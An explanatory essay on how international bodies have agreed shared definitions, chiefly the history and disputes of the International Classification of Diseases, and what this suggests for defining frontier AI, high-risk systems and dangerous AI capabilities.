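# How international bodies agree shared definitions, and what that implies for dangerous AI capabilities

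## What a shared definition is and what it has to do

A shared definition is an agreement between several parties about what a word covers. Governments, companies and scientists need one to add up figures from different places, to write rules that mean the same thing in different countries, and to settle in advance at what point somebody must act. International bodies have drafted such agreements for well over a century. The best known, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), goes back to a list of causes of death from 1893, according to the US public health agency, the CDC. Others cover occupations, industries, traded goods and chemicals that could serve as weapons.

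Contested AI terms such as "frontier AI", "high-risk" and "dangerous capability" now appear in laws, company policies and talks between governments, but no international body has set definitions that apply everywhere.

Three organisations come up often in this field. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, maintains the ICD. The UN Statistical Commission brings together chief statisticians from member states and approves common standards for official figures, including the one for classifying industries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of about forty mostly rich countries. It compares its members' economies and policies and issues recommendations to them, including one on AI.

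### Names, categories and lines

A nomenclature is a list of approved names. A town's street register, for example, lists one official name for each street without grouping the streets. From 1975, WHO worked with a council of medical organisations on an International Nomenclature of Diseases, which was meant to give every disease a single recommended name that was unambiguous and, if possible, based on the cause. The drafters kept names such as Hodgkin disease and Parkinson disease, which don't describe the disease, because doctors already used them so widely.

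A classification is a set of categories that do not overlap and together cover everything, and people use it to sort and count cases. Household recycling, for example, has one bin each for paper, glass and food, and a last bin for whatever remains. According to the World Health Organization's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems* (2004), "the element of grouping" separates a classification from a nomenclature. A nomenclature needs a separate title for every known disease, while a classification can put many rare diseases under one heading.

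A threshold is a line that someone sets in advance, and crossing it triggers a duty or a safeguard. For example, a fairground ride may have a minimum height of 1.2 metres. The operator uses height to judge whether the harness will hold a child, because a mark on a post gives a quick answer that few parents dispute. Many thresholds use something easy to measure in place of the thing that matters, and they fail when the measurement is a poor guide to it.

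People easily mistake a new name for a new category. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term by reference to the existing statutory definition of AI, so it covers the same systems as before. Technology companies mostly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so people are likely to misread the new term. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old one. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which could change which systems the term covers.

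### The jobs a definition does

Shared definitions make counts comparable. Countries report deaths to WHO's mortality database under the ICD's three-character codes, so researchers can compare deaths from a disease across countries. Shared definitions also make rules apply to the same things. When two governments agree a tariff on a product, customs officers in both countries need to recognise the same product. Finally, shared definitions can set thresholds that trigger action.

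A definition that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. Statisticians can tolerate some mistakes at the edge of a category, because a few misclassified cases barely change a national total. Such mistakes matter more in a rule, because each one can change whether somebody has to pay. A definition used as a trigger must also let people tell, before the harm happens, whether a case has crossed the line.

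Problems often start when a law or contract uses a category that was drawn up for counting. Hoffmann and Chamie (1999), in *Standard Statistical Classifications*, a paper for the UN Statistical Commission, gave the example of insurance schemes, which may pay out differently for a suicide than for an accident even when the immediate cause of death is the same. They thought that whoever writes a statistical category into a law or contract should answer for the results, rather than the body that maintains the classification. They also described how an earlier WHO classification of disabilities, though meant only to describe, left some disabled people and their families feeling blamed or singled out, and how some countries postponed their disability surveys until the drafters could change the language.

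### How a category can change a trend

In a hypothetical country, 1,000 people die every year, always from the same causes in the same proportions. Its statistical office sorts the deaths into heart disease (300), lung disease (200) and other (500). The office then adopts a new edition of the classification that adds a category for dementia, and coders file 100 deaths there. Under the old edition, 80 of these would have gone under "other". The remaining 20 would have gone under heart disease, because the old rules told coders to record the heart failure that came at the end.

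The published figures now show heart deaths falling from 300 to 280, or about 7 per cent, and dementia deaths rising from zero to 100, although nobody's health has changed. The table below sorts the same 1,000 deaths under both editions.

| | New: heart | New: lung | New: dementia | New: other | Total, old edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: heart | 280 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 300 |
| Old: lung | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
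| Old: other | 0 | 0 | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Total, new edition | 280 | 200 | 100 | 420 | 1,000 |

"Other" is the residual category, which holds whatever fits no named category. A classification that claims to cover everything needs one unless its named categories already do so. The international list of occupations, for instance, has a code 2269 for health professionals "not elsewhere classified". WHO wants as few conditions as possible to be recorded in residual categories because the resulting tables don't show what those conditions are. In the example country, 100 people died of dementia each year and 80 of them were recorded under "other", so the office counted their deaths but readers of its tables could not have known the cause. New things tend to be recorded in the residual category first.

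The office's switch to the new edition was a revision, a periodic overhaul of the whole classification. Hoffmann and Chamie recommended leaving 15 to 20 years between revisions unless there is compelling evidence for an earlier one. An update is a smaller change between revisions. For the ICD's tenth edition, WHO settled on minor updates every year and major ones every three years if needed. Specialists differ somewhat on where to draw the line between updates and revisions. Hoffmann and Chamie counted adding new, more detailed categories as updating. The draft *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022), written for the UN's expert committee on classifications (UNCEISC), calls for a new version when a category is added. The disagreement matters to some extent because small updates can accumulate until old and new figures are no longer comparable.

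Statisticians have two tools for repairing the break in a trend. The first, a correspondence table, lists which old categories map to which new ones. In the example, it would show that the old "heart disease" category now splits between heart disease and dementia, that "other" splits between other and dementia, and that lung disease carries over in full. It doesn't show how many cases move between categories. To find that out, the office needs the second tool, dual coding, in which coders classify the same cases under both editions. The table above was produced by dual coding.

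Suppose that a year later the office counts 252 heart deaths under the new edition. Compared with the old figure of 300, that looks like a fall of 16 per cent. But dual coding has shown that the new edition counts only 280 of every 300 deaths that the old one classified as heart disease, so 252 new-style deaths correspond to 252 × 300 ÷ 280 = 270 old-style ones. The real fall is 10 per cent, and the other 6 percentage points come from the change of definition. Hoffmann and Chamie cautioned that such a conversion factor holds only while it stays stable over time and across the groups to which the office applies it. In an ageing country, the share of old "heart" deaths that were really dementia would gradually rise, making the factor inaccurate.

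The problem is worse when a count triggers a legal obligation. If a law in this country requires the government to fund a screening programme for any named cause with more than 90 deaths a year, the new edition obliges it to fund one for dementia, even though only the categories have changed. The spending may be wise, but it follows from a decision by the people who drafted the categories, who may never have heard of the law.

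### How binding a definition can be

Most statistical classifications are recommendations. The Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *What is covered by UN International Family of Classifications?* says the UN Statistical Commission and similar bodies approve them "as guidelines". The UN Statistics Division's *Statistical Classifications* describes UNCEISC as the central coordinating body. UNCEISC accepts that countries will adapt the categories to their own conditions, but asks that they be able to report at least at the broader levels. Governments have a practical reason to adopt a common scheme, because fifty countries that each kept their own would need 1,225 pairwise comparisons to read one another's figures, instead of fifty links to the common one.

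WHO has a stronger instrument. Its constitution lets the World Health Assembly, where the member states vote, adopt regulations on the naming of diseases and causes of death. After due notice, these bind every member that has not sent in a rejection or reservation within a set period. A government that does nothing is bound, whereas international law usually binds a state only if it consents. The Assembly used this power to adopt the Nomenclature Regulations, which set out how members must classify deaths and publish the statistics.

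A treaty binds only the states that join it, but its requirements can be strict. The Harmonized System is the World Customs Organization's code list for traded goods. States that join its convention agree to use all of its headings and subheadings in their tariffs without changing them, but they may add finer subdivisions.

A definition's legal force is a poor guide to its influence, however. In 2019 the OECD adopted a non-binding recommendation that defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The US Congress copied the wording into federal law, where it is binding. The OECD rewrote its definition in 2023, but the US Code still had the 2019 wording when Giella quoted it in December 2026.

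### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could enable severe harm, such as give substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The term "high-risk" is used less consistently. In EU law, it means that a system's intended use falls in a listed area, so the system carries extra duties, but some writers use it for any highly capable system that runs critical infrastructure.

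The thresholds also differ in kind. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as guiding an untrained person through making a known toxin. A risk threshold is an amount of expected harm, combining likelihood and severity, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count these operations before the model exists, when they cannot yet measure its abilities or the harm it causes, so the count is a stand-in for those, like the child's height at the fairground.

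*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a late 2023 survey by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest inventory of this vocabulary. It collects 101 definitions of 69 terms, including about twenty for "artificial general intelligence". The survey found that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, and that the boundaries between them are not always clear. The vocabulary has kept growing. The glossary behind *101 AI governance key terms for 2025*, which the professional association IAPP keeps for people who work in the field, grew from 61 concepts in 2023 to more than 100.

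The term "frontier model" shows what this does in practice. The survey found at least three ways of defining it: by training compute (one proposal was 10^26 operations), by comparison with the best existing models, or by the presence of dangerous capabilities. A hypothetical model that used half that much compute, equaled the best model on the market and had no dangerous capabilities would be a frontier model by comparison but not by the other two tests. Writers also disagree about the comparison, with some requiring a frontier model to match the best existing models and others requiring it to exceed them. Once a better model came out, the hypothetical one would no longer be a frontier model by comparison, even though it had not changed.

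Each kind of definition has drawbacks. Regulators must keep revising a definition that compares models with the current best, and it can exempt a model that is still harmful but no longer among the best. A definition based on compute may not track the abilities that worry people. A list of dangerous capabilities needs less revision, and *Concepts in advanced AI governance* describes definitions by risk as the most promising basis for regulation. But these definitions depend on tests that can detect or predict the capabilities in advance, and nobody can be sure the list is complete.

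These terms also differ in what they classify. Hoffmann and Chamie held that the drafters of a classification must first fix its unit, the thing placed in exactly one category. For occupations the unit is the job, and for education it is the course or programme. "Frontier" describes a model, while "high-risk" in the European sense describes a system put to a particular use. A risk threshold applies to expected harm, which depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place. A hospital's triage software could run on a frontier model with a dangerous capability and also be high-risk, so these terms cannot be categories in a single classification. They also do not form a nomenclature as long as one name has twenty meanings.

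Laws written around the wrong term have failed before. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers reached that speed, and officials had to raise the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send warheads through space without technically placing them in orbit. The first definition failed because technology advanced, but the second failed because a government exploited a gap between the treaty's wording and its purpose, which updates to match technical progress would not have closed.

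The two questions about the AI terms are whether governments and companies could give them one international meaning, and whether anyone could keep that meaning current as the models change. According to the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, a good legal definition is both precise and flexible, as well as understandable, practicable and neither too broad nor too narrow. The survey that reports his criteria describes all such lists as contested and probably incomplete. Precision makes agreement between countries worth having, but the precise parts of a definition are also the ones that go out of date.

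## Agreeing a list of causes of death, 1853 to 1948

The ICD grew out of the first International Statistical Congress, held in Brussels in September 1853, where statisticians asked for a uniform international list of causes of death. *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011) traces the idea to the Great Exhibition in London two years earlier, which displayed industrial products from many countries and led visiting statisticians to think about what else countries could compare. Only a few countries published figures on causes of death at the time, and they described diseases in different ways. Some delegates thought a uniform list was impossible, because doctors had trained in different places and called diseases whatever they chose. The Congress still gave two doctors the job of agreeing on one before the next meeting.

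### Farr and d'Espine

William Farr compiled death statistics at the General Register Office in London, and Marc d'Espine did similar work for the canton of Geneva. According to Lewes (1988), in *Dr Marc d'Espine's Statistical Nosology*, they were the only two men in Europe attempting this in the late 1830s. Each found the existing medical lists useless for counting deaths and drew up his own. They thought well of each other but had been disagreeing in print since 1840.

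Farr sorted deaths into five groups: epidemic diseases, constitutional diseases, local diseases arranged by part of the body, diseases of development, and violence. D'Espine sorted them first by how long the illness had lasted, separating sudden deaths, acute diseases lasting hours, days or weeks, and chronic diseases lasting months or years. He therefore put acute and chronic pneumonia in different classes, while Farr's principle would keep both with the diseases of the lungs. Some later histories say that d'Espine grouped diseases by their nature, as gouty, herpetic and so on, but in the documents Lewes examined, such labels appear only as subdivisions of the duration classes.

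Farr and d'Espine wanted different things from the figures. Farr believed that governments could stop epidemic diseases with sanitary measures, so he wanted them in one class, as an "index of salubrity" that showed how healthy a place was. D'Espine had trained in pathology in Paris and wanted to find out what caused diseases. He objected that nobody could label a disease epidemic in advance, since it might be epidemic in one country and sporadic in another. They also worked with very different records. Geneva had about 1,500 deaths a year, and d'Espine got two doctors' reports on each. Farr's office received about 150,000 certificates in its first six months, and on some of them the cause was only an informant's guess. More medical evidence would probably not have settled the argument, because each list already suited its author's purpose.

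In 1855 William Farr and Marc d'Espine gave the Congress's Paris meeting two separate lists, which the organisers said could have been predicted. The two men did agree on names, and with doctors from several other countries they drew up a list of 139 causes of death in seven languages, which the Congress approved. In modern terms, the Congress had agreed a nomenclature (what to call the causes) but left open the classification (how to group them). The 139 items sat under seven loose headings, and one of these, for well-defined diseases, held 97 of them. The president of the committee that discussed the lists said that grouping was secondary, and that the main thing was to list the diseases common enough to interest a statistician.

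### Why the 1855 list won little acceptance

Wyler (1929), in *Nomenclatures suisse et internationale des causes de décès*, wrote that the Congress accepted the compromise list but that nobody used it. Moriyama and colleagues point out, however, that most national lists included its diseases, though often in a different order.

Much of the resistance came from doctors. At the Paris meeting and again in Vienna in 1857, some argued that statisticians had no right to dictate to medical men, that a standard list would hold back progress, and that doctors should be free to name diseases as they liked. The Vienna meeting still resolved that doctors should report causes of death using only the names on the list, but it had no way to enforce this. Even getting doctors to report a cause at all was hard. French doctors did not all accept that duty until 1906. Belgium began collecting causes of death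 in 1867 with 116 categories and cut them to 33 in 1874 because it had so much trouble gathering the information.

The list also lost its champions. D'Espine died in March 1860, four months before the Congress met in London. Farr organised the agenda for that meeting and left causes of death off it, arguing that delegates had discussed the subject enough. He had little reason to reopen it, since his own system was working in Britain and spreading to British colonies. Moriyama and colleagues report revisions in 1864, 1874, 1880 and 1886, the first on Farr's model, but Lewes says the Congress never raised the question of an international standard again. The Congress collapsed in 1878, so someone else must have made at least the last two revisions. By the end of the 1880s most countries and cities that published figures had their own lists, and the most important of these followed Farr in arranging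 diseases by part of the body.

### What Bertillon did differently

The International Statistical Institute, a learned society founded in 1885 to replace the Congress, took up the subject again in Vienna in 1891. It asked Jacques Bertillon, who ran the statistical office of the City of Paris, to prepare a list. His grandfather, the botanist and statistician Achille Guillard, had proposed the original resolution in 1853. Bertillon presented his classification in Chicago in 1893 and the Institute adopted it.

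By then he had been working on it for eight years. Paris had used it since 1885 and other French towns had adopted it, so clerks already knew how to use the scheme the Institute was judging. According to Wyler, the Paris list combined the English list, the Swiss list and several German ones.

Bertillon offered three lists, of 44, 99 and 161 conditions, with each shorter list summarising the longer ones, as a Swiss delegate had requested in Vienna. A town that counted cancer of each organ separately could add up its figures and compare the total with that of a town that counted only "cancer". Offices with few staff could therefore join without larger offices giving up detail.

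Bertillon arranged diseases mainly by part of the body, as Farr had, because groupings based on the nature of diseases tended to lose their meaning over time, while individual diseases remained recognisable and ideas about them changed slowly. Doctors in 1893 might disagree about what caused an illness and still agree that it was in the kidneys. He made an exception for diseases such as tuberculosis, which can attack many organs. D'Espine had complained that Farr's arrangement would scatter these across the list, and Bertillon kept all tuberculosis together and subdivided it by site. He also put diseases that doctors found hard to tell apart next to each other, so anyone who doubted the split between two neighbouring categories could add them together and still have a usable figure.

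He added residual categories where needed, with titles beginning "other diseases of". The 1855 list had catch-alls only for ill-defined and unknown causes, so a clerk had no obvious place to record a rare but well-understood disease of the liver.

Perhaps Bertillon's most important change was to make clerks, rather than doctors, follow the standard. The Congress had tried to make every doctor use the approved names. Bertillon let doctors write what they liked and gave the clerks who processed the certificates a kind of medical dictionary, which listed the category for each term. He also wrote rules for awkward cases, such as certificates that gave two causes, no site, or an operation instead of a disease. Clerks were to classify what the doctor had written, not guess what the doctor meant. This largely answered the doctors' objection about their freedom to name diseases, and an office needed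 to train only its clerks. It also required a very large index, compiled separately for each language because a word-for-word translation from French often made no sense. The English index to the 1909 edition filled 1,044 typewritten pages.

### A revision every ten years

In 1897 the American Public Health Association recommended the list to registrars in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The next year it proposed that an international committee revise the list every ten years to keep up with medicine. The Institute approved the outline of this plan in 1899. In the same resolution it urged the statistical offices of Europe to adopt the existing list "without revision", so that arguments about improvements would not delay a common start.

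Under the Association's plan, each country would collect suggestions from doctors, pathologists, public health experts and other users of the figures. It would make only unavoidable changes, to keep the figures continuous. Only countries that had adopted the list would send delegations to the revision conference, which gave governments that wanted a say a reason to adopt it first.

The plan would also have given each country one vote for every 1,000 deaths it registered and required a two-thirds majority for any change. England and Wales, with more than 300,000 deaths a year in Farr's time, would have had over 300 votes, and a place the size of Geneva one or two. Countries that together registered a little over a third of the deaths could have blocked any change, and a country that did not register deaths would have had no vote.

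Delegates rarely needed the rule, because Bertillon built a consensus before each conference met. He wrote to statistical offices well in advance, collated their replies and circulated a draft. For the 1920 revision he sent his proposals to more than 500 people. It is hard to judge how willingly people agreed, because until recently officials destroyed the records of each revision's negotiations. The surviving records from the early decades are mostly letters of individuals and committees. WHO's archive in Geneva has carefully boxed files on the smallpox campaign but nothing comparable on the ICD. The people who ran the revisions thought that only the agreed list was of scientific interest and that the arguments behind it were not worth keeping. Historians can therefore find out what went into each edition much more easily than what people asked for and failed to get.

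The first revision conference met in Paris in August 1900. Some delegates disliked the main headings, and Bertillon replied that these were only for convenience and did not appear in the shortest list. The delegates agreed to recommend that their governments use the revised list from January 1901, but no government was obliged to accept it. The French government convened the conferences, and the City of Paris paid for those of 1900 and 1909, according to a League of Nations handbook reproduced in LONSEA's *International Commission for the Decennial Revision of the International Lists of Diseases*.

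The conferences were meant to meet every ten years, but the second met in July 1909 instead of 1910 because the US Census Office wanted the new edition in time to calculate death rates from the 1910 census. The First World War and a lack of money delayed the third. Knud Stowman, a statistician then working for the League of Red Cross Societies, recalled in *World Health Statistics* that the league put up $5,000 and the conference went ahead in 1920. The system still depended heavily on Bertillon, who then fell seriously ill before he could finish the notes saying which diseases belonged in which category. Countries had to prepare their 1921 figures with only partial guidance, and the complete French edition did not appear until 1923.

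### Comparable with themselves

By 1899 offices across North America, in parts of South America and in some European cities used Bertillon's list. Most European governments were interested but did not want to give up the lists they had. Ten years later Bertillon reported users in the Americas, Australia, Japan and much of Europe. He told the Institute that countries wanted to be comparable with each other "but above all comparable with themselves". In Britain, for example, local health authorities used the international list while the national registrars kept their own list, descended from Farr's, until they switched in 1911. Forty-three countries adopted the 1920 revision.

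These counts overstate how uniform the figures were. Wyler, chief statistician at the Swiss federal statistical office, noted in 1929 that Germany, Italy, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries still had not adopted the list, and that France and Belgium used only the short version. France did so even though it hosted every conference to revise the detailed list.

Wyler also measured how much comparability Switzerland lost by keeping its own list. The Swiss list had 510 subdivisions and the draft international one had 257. About 40 per cent of the international subdivisions had an exact Swiss counterpart, and combining some categories raised the share to 71 per cent. The rest could not be matched from the published totals, because the two lists grouped deaths differently, though each choice was reasonable. The Swiss counted measles together with rubella, while the international list counted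 measles alone. The category for convulsions in children ended at age one in the Swiss list and at age five in the international one. For deaths in fires, the Swiss recorded whether smoke or burns had killed the person, while the international list recorded the fire.

Switzerland kept its list for the reasons Bertillon had described. Switching to the international list would have lost detail and made comparison with earlier Swiss figures very difficult, and Swiss doctors knew the existing scheme. Wyler was defending his own office's work, but he had a point that international agreement meant losing detail. The 1929 list did not separate cancers from other malignant tumours, because doctors in several countries lacked the means to tell them apart. Swiss doctors could, and between 1921 and 1928 they reported 42,368 deaths from cancer and 2,440 from other malignant tumours.

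The list also fitted some parts of the world better than others. A South African doctor complained early on that it under-represented tropical diseases. The 1929 conference removed the separate categories for infectious diseases that caused deaths in only a few countries. Those countries were to report them in footnotes instead.

### Two owners

The League of Nations, the association of governments founded after the First World War, set up a health organisation in the early 1920s and wanted to standardise its members' health statistics. By 1923 its statisticians were treating the list of causes of death as part of that work, although the International Statistical Institute still officially ran the revisions. The two bodies were rivals partly because the Institute was made up of statisticians, while the League's health staff had a more medical outlook. Discontent with earlier revisions also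 contributed. According to Lin's *The Language of Health Administrations*, some American officials had felt marginal in those revisions, and the Scandinavian countries hoped that a new organiser would take account of their own list, so both pressed the League to step in. Stowman, who was not a neutral witness because he had moved to the League with the Red Cross statistics office, later wrote that Bertillon himself had wanted the list to go to the League.

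The two bodies settled the matter by creating a Mixed Commission of four members from each, plus the Institute's director and the president of the League's health committee. The French government remained the convener. Formally, the League was now the main organiser and the Institute a consultant, but the Commission worked from a preliminary draft by Michel Huber, the head of French national statistics, who had taken over Bertillon's role at the Institute. Borowy (2003), in *Counting death and disease*, calls the period a mixture of "institutional rivalry and cooperation". Cooperation was easier because many of the same experts served both organisations.

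Thirty-eight countries sent delegations to the 1929 conference, which approved a detailed list of 155 main categories. The Commission also recommended dual coding for one or more years of deaths, which partly addressed the concern that had kept Switzerland out.

The next conference, in October 1938, repeated the advice and named 1940 as the year to code twice. It also tried to make the break smaller. Doctors had come to see two disorders of the nervous system, tabes dorsalis and general paralysis, as effects of syphilis, so the conference moved them to the infectious diseases. Where possible, it gave each disease it moved its own category, so statisticians could add the moved diseases back to get the old total for the nervous system. Countries could also use optional subdivisions to stay in line with the 1929 edition.

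The conference was less successful politically. Only 22 countries came, and Lin reports that just one, the United Kingdom, sent a representative with diplomatic powers. Canada offered its own list of illnesses as the basis for an international one, but the conference did not debate it, according to *From ILCD to ICD-10*, a chronology by BfArM, the federal agency that maintains the classification in Germany. War broke out the following year.

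### The sixth revision and its three drafters

The conference had left the US government to study how to choose one cause of death for the statistics. Doctors often list several on a death certificate. A man with diabetes might develop gangrene and die of blood poisoning, and countries differed on which of the three to count. In 1945 the State Department set up a committee on the question, with Canadian members and British advisers. Hospitals and insurers also increasingly needed to count illnesses, and Canada, Britain and the United States had each had to invent a code for this. The committee decided to produce one list for both illnesses and causes of death.

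A subcommittee from three countries drafted the list in Washington in 1946. Offices in Canada, the United States, and England and Wales then tested it on their own records of deaths and illnesses, and the subcommittee corrected the problems they found. A committee of experts appointed by WHO's interim body proposed amendments and sent the list to governments. In April 1948 delegates from 29 countries met in Paris and approved it unanimously on the first day. The first World Health Assembly adopted it that July, to take effect in 1950.

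The new list had about 800 categories, compared with 200 in 1938. It came with a standard form for death certificates and rules for picking the underlying cause, the condition that began the chain of events leading to death. It had a new section for mental disorders. It also classified injuries twice. If a sailor slipped on a ship's ladder and broke an ankle, one code recorded the fall and another the fracture. Earlier editions had tried to cover both in one set of overlapping categories. The drafters also left gaps in the numbering, which let later editions add categories without renumbering the rest. For example, cancers of the mouth and throat took the codes 140 to 148, and 149 stayed empty so that the next group could begin at 150.

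So three countries wrote most of the new material, and they tested it mainly on their own patients. The conference could hardly have examined 800 categories in a day, so the real decisions came earlier, in the drafting and in the comments on the draft. The drafters kept Farr's grouping by site and nearly all of Bertillon's main sections, because dozens of countries had decades of figures arranged that way. In *The Sixth Revision of the International Lists of Diseases*, Marshall, a Canadian government statistician, attributed the quick agreement to this continuity and to everybody having long wanted a code for illnesses. He also praised the participants for giving up national codes they had spent years developing. Moriyama and Robb-Smith sat on the drafting subcommittee, so the fullest accounts of how smoothly it went come from people who had helped to write the list.

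WHO's Nomenclature Regulations gave the list a legal force that Bertillon's never had. In *Popularization at a Global Scale*, a later chapter of the same book, Lin argues that whether a country used the list still depended on its administration. Many countries had too few doctors to certify deaths and too few clerks to code them. In April 1950 the foreign ministry of the Republic of China, whose government had by then retreated to Taiwan, wrote that the situation in China did not allow it to apply the new edition.

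## Disputed disease categories and their revision since 1948

Since 1948, doctors, patients, companies and governments have argued over what the ICD should list. WHO has replaced the revision conferences of Bertillon's day with a website where anyone can propose a change. The Nomenclature Regulations that China's foreign ministry said it could not apply in 1950 still exist, in a shorter version from 1967.

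### A binding rule with no penalty

Articles 21 and 22 of the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) make the Nomenclature Regulations binding on every member that does not opt out in time. WHO conventions, by contrast, need a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and bind only the members that accept them through their own constitutional procedures.

Under the regulations that WHO (1967) issued, members that compile statistics on deaths and illness must use the current revision of the ICD "as adopted from time to time" by the Assembly. A member that accepted the rules in 1967 therefore accepted each later edition in advance, unless it objects within six months of WHO's notice of that edition. Late objections have no effect. Members must follow WHO's recommendations on coding rules and age groups only "as far as possible".

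The binding rule sets no penalty. WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* (2025), a set of answers for governments, describes the latest edition as the mandated standard, in effect since 1 January 2022. It also tells countries that they can keep using ICD-10 for as long as necessary, and that nothing will happen to those that miss the timetable. A government that dislikes a new edition therefore has little reason to file a formal objection, because it can delay adopting the edition instead. The rule's main effect is probably to settle which edition counts as the standard.

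### Homosexuality

The sixth revision listed homosexuality among the sexual deviations in its new section for mental disorders. The eighth revision gave it its own code.

Opponents of the diagnosis of homosexuality first put pressure on the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes its own manual of mental disorders. From 1970 gay activists disrupted its meetings, arguing that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions from patients and prisoners and that the label served to justify discrimination. They could cite a 1957 experiment in which the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men who were not in treatment. Expert judges could not tell from the results which men were gay. The association's trustees removed the diagnosis in December 1973. Opponents of the removal forced a vote of the members, and 58 per cent backed the trustees.

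Part of the association's task was to decide what a mental disorder was, which no experiment could settle, though critics objected to deciding a medical question by ballot. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change, proposed that a condition should count only if it regularly caused distress or impaired a person's functioning, and homosexuality did not meet that test.

WHO took much longer. The ninth revision, which the Assembly adopted in 1976, kept the code for homosexuality but told coders to use it whether or not they considered homosexuality a mental disorder. Employers and courts still took anything in the chapter on mental disorders to be an illness. Some countries dropped the code before WHO did. Sweden's health board removed it from the national version in 1979, after activists had occupied the board's building, and Denmark did the same in 1981.

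WHO's experts left the code out of the tenth revision, which the Assembly adopted as a whole on 17 May 1990. But the new edition added a category, "egodystonic sexual orientation", for people who wished their orientation were different, with a note that orientation alone was not a disorder. A WHO working group led by the psychologist Susan Cochran reviewed this category for ICD-11 and reported in 2014 that it had no clinical use, since a gay person with depression could receive the same diagnosis as anyone else with depression. ICD-11 dropped the category. The change took more than 45 years, from the American vote to the Assembly's adoption of ICD-11 in 2019.

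### Gaming disorder

The dispute over gaming disorder was about whether to add a diagnosis. ICD-11 places it beside gambling disorder and defines it by three features: the person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite harm. The pattern must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least 12 months. A teenager who plays for six hours a day but keeps up with school and friends does not meet this definition.

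The pressure to include gaming disorder in ICD-11 came mostly from clinicians who treated heavy players, many of them in East Asia. WHO held yearly expert meetings on the subject from 2014, the first three in Tokyo, Seoul and Hong Kong. Supporters argued that patients were already coming to clinics, and that without a code nobody could count them or easily pay for their care. Some critics reported that a WHO official had told them of heavy pressure from Asian countries.

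While WHO was drafting the category of gaming disorder, Espen Aarseth, a games researcher in Copenhagen, and 25 other scholars published a paper asking WHO to drop it. They argued that the research was poor, that its criteria were borrowed from those for drug use and gambling, and that specialists did not agree on the symptoms. They also feared that a formal diagnosis would feed a moral panic and lead parents and doctors to treat healthy children as ill. The 2013 edition of the American psychiatric manual had more cautiously listed internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study.

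Saunders, Rumpf and other clinicians replied that the requirement of serious impairment protected ordinary players, and that a clear definition would improve research. The two sides were partly addressing different issues, since the clinicians were defending the wording of the definition and the critics were worried about how people who had never read it would use the label.

The games industry, which had more at stake, made some of the same points. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents American games companies, said the diagnosis would trivialise conditions such as depression. In May 2019 trade bodies from several continents asked governments to reconsider, but the Assembly adopted ICD-11 that month with gaming disorder included.

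In South Korea, the health ministry then wanted to adopt the gaming disorder category, but the culture ministry, which promotes the country's large games industry, opposed it. In July 2019 the prime minister's office set up a joint body of officials, doctors and industry representatives to find a compromise. Korean law requires the national classification to follow the international one, so opponents have also tried to loosen that requirement. More than seven years after the industry failed to block the category in Geneva, the national edition, in force since January 2026, still follows ICD-10 and leaves gaming disorder out. The next edition is not due until about 2030.

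### Traditional medicine

ICD-11 also has a chapter on conditions from traditional medicine. The governments of China, Japan and Korea backed its first part, which covers diagnoses that originated in ancient China and that practitioners also use in Japan and Korea. One is "liver qi stagnation", which describes a blocked flow of vital energy. The 2025 release added a second part, backed by India, for the Indian systems of Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani.

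Supporters of the chapter on traditional medicine argued that hundreds of millions of people use such treatments and that health ministries could not count them. According to the World Health Organization, the chapter makes it possible to measure how often people use these treatments, what they cost, and whether they are safe and effective.

Many scientists objected. *Nature* published an editorial in 2019 warning that the decision could backfire, because people would take inclusion in the ICD as a sign that the treatments worked. European science academies made a similar complaint later that year. WHO replied that listing a condition did not mean endorsing any treatment for it. Critics also argued that counting patients with liver qi stagnation produces useful research only if two practitioners who examine the same patient would choose the same label, and that a shared code does not ensure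 this.

WHO limited the effect of the traditional medicine chapter by keeping it separate from the rest of the ICD. Countries need not use it, it is not meant for recording causes of death, and coders should always add a code from the ordinary chapters. A clinic in Seoul would therefore record a patient's tension headache in the usual way and add the traditional pattern beside it, so the national headache count would not change. This protects the statistics, but it does not answer the objection about prestige, which is to the chapter being in the ICD at all.

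### "Old age"

ICD-10 listed "senility" among the symptoms and ill-defined conditions, under the code R54. The code mostly covered very old people whose doctors could give no more specific diagnosis. The word had become insulting and doctors seldom used it, so WHO's drafters replaced it in ICD-11 with "old age", under the code MG2A.

They also created an extension code, XT9T, for "ageing-related" conditions. Coders attach extension codes to other codes to add detail. The definition of XT9T attributed these conditions to "pathological processes" that make the body less able to adapt and advance in later life.

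The new codes had supporters outside WHO. *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11*, a January 2022 article from a foundation that promotes longevity research, credits them to Daria Khaltourina of the International Longevity Alliance. Many longevity researchers want medicine to treat ageing as a disease because they expect that to encourage companies and scientists to develop drugs against it. WHO described the change as a matter of polite wording, but it also suited people who wanted to change what counts as illness.

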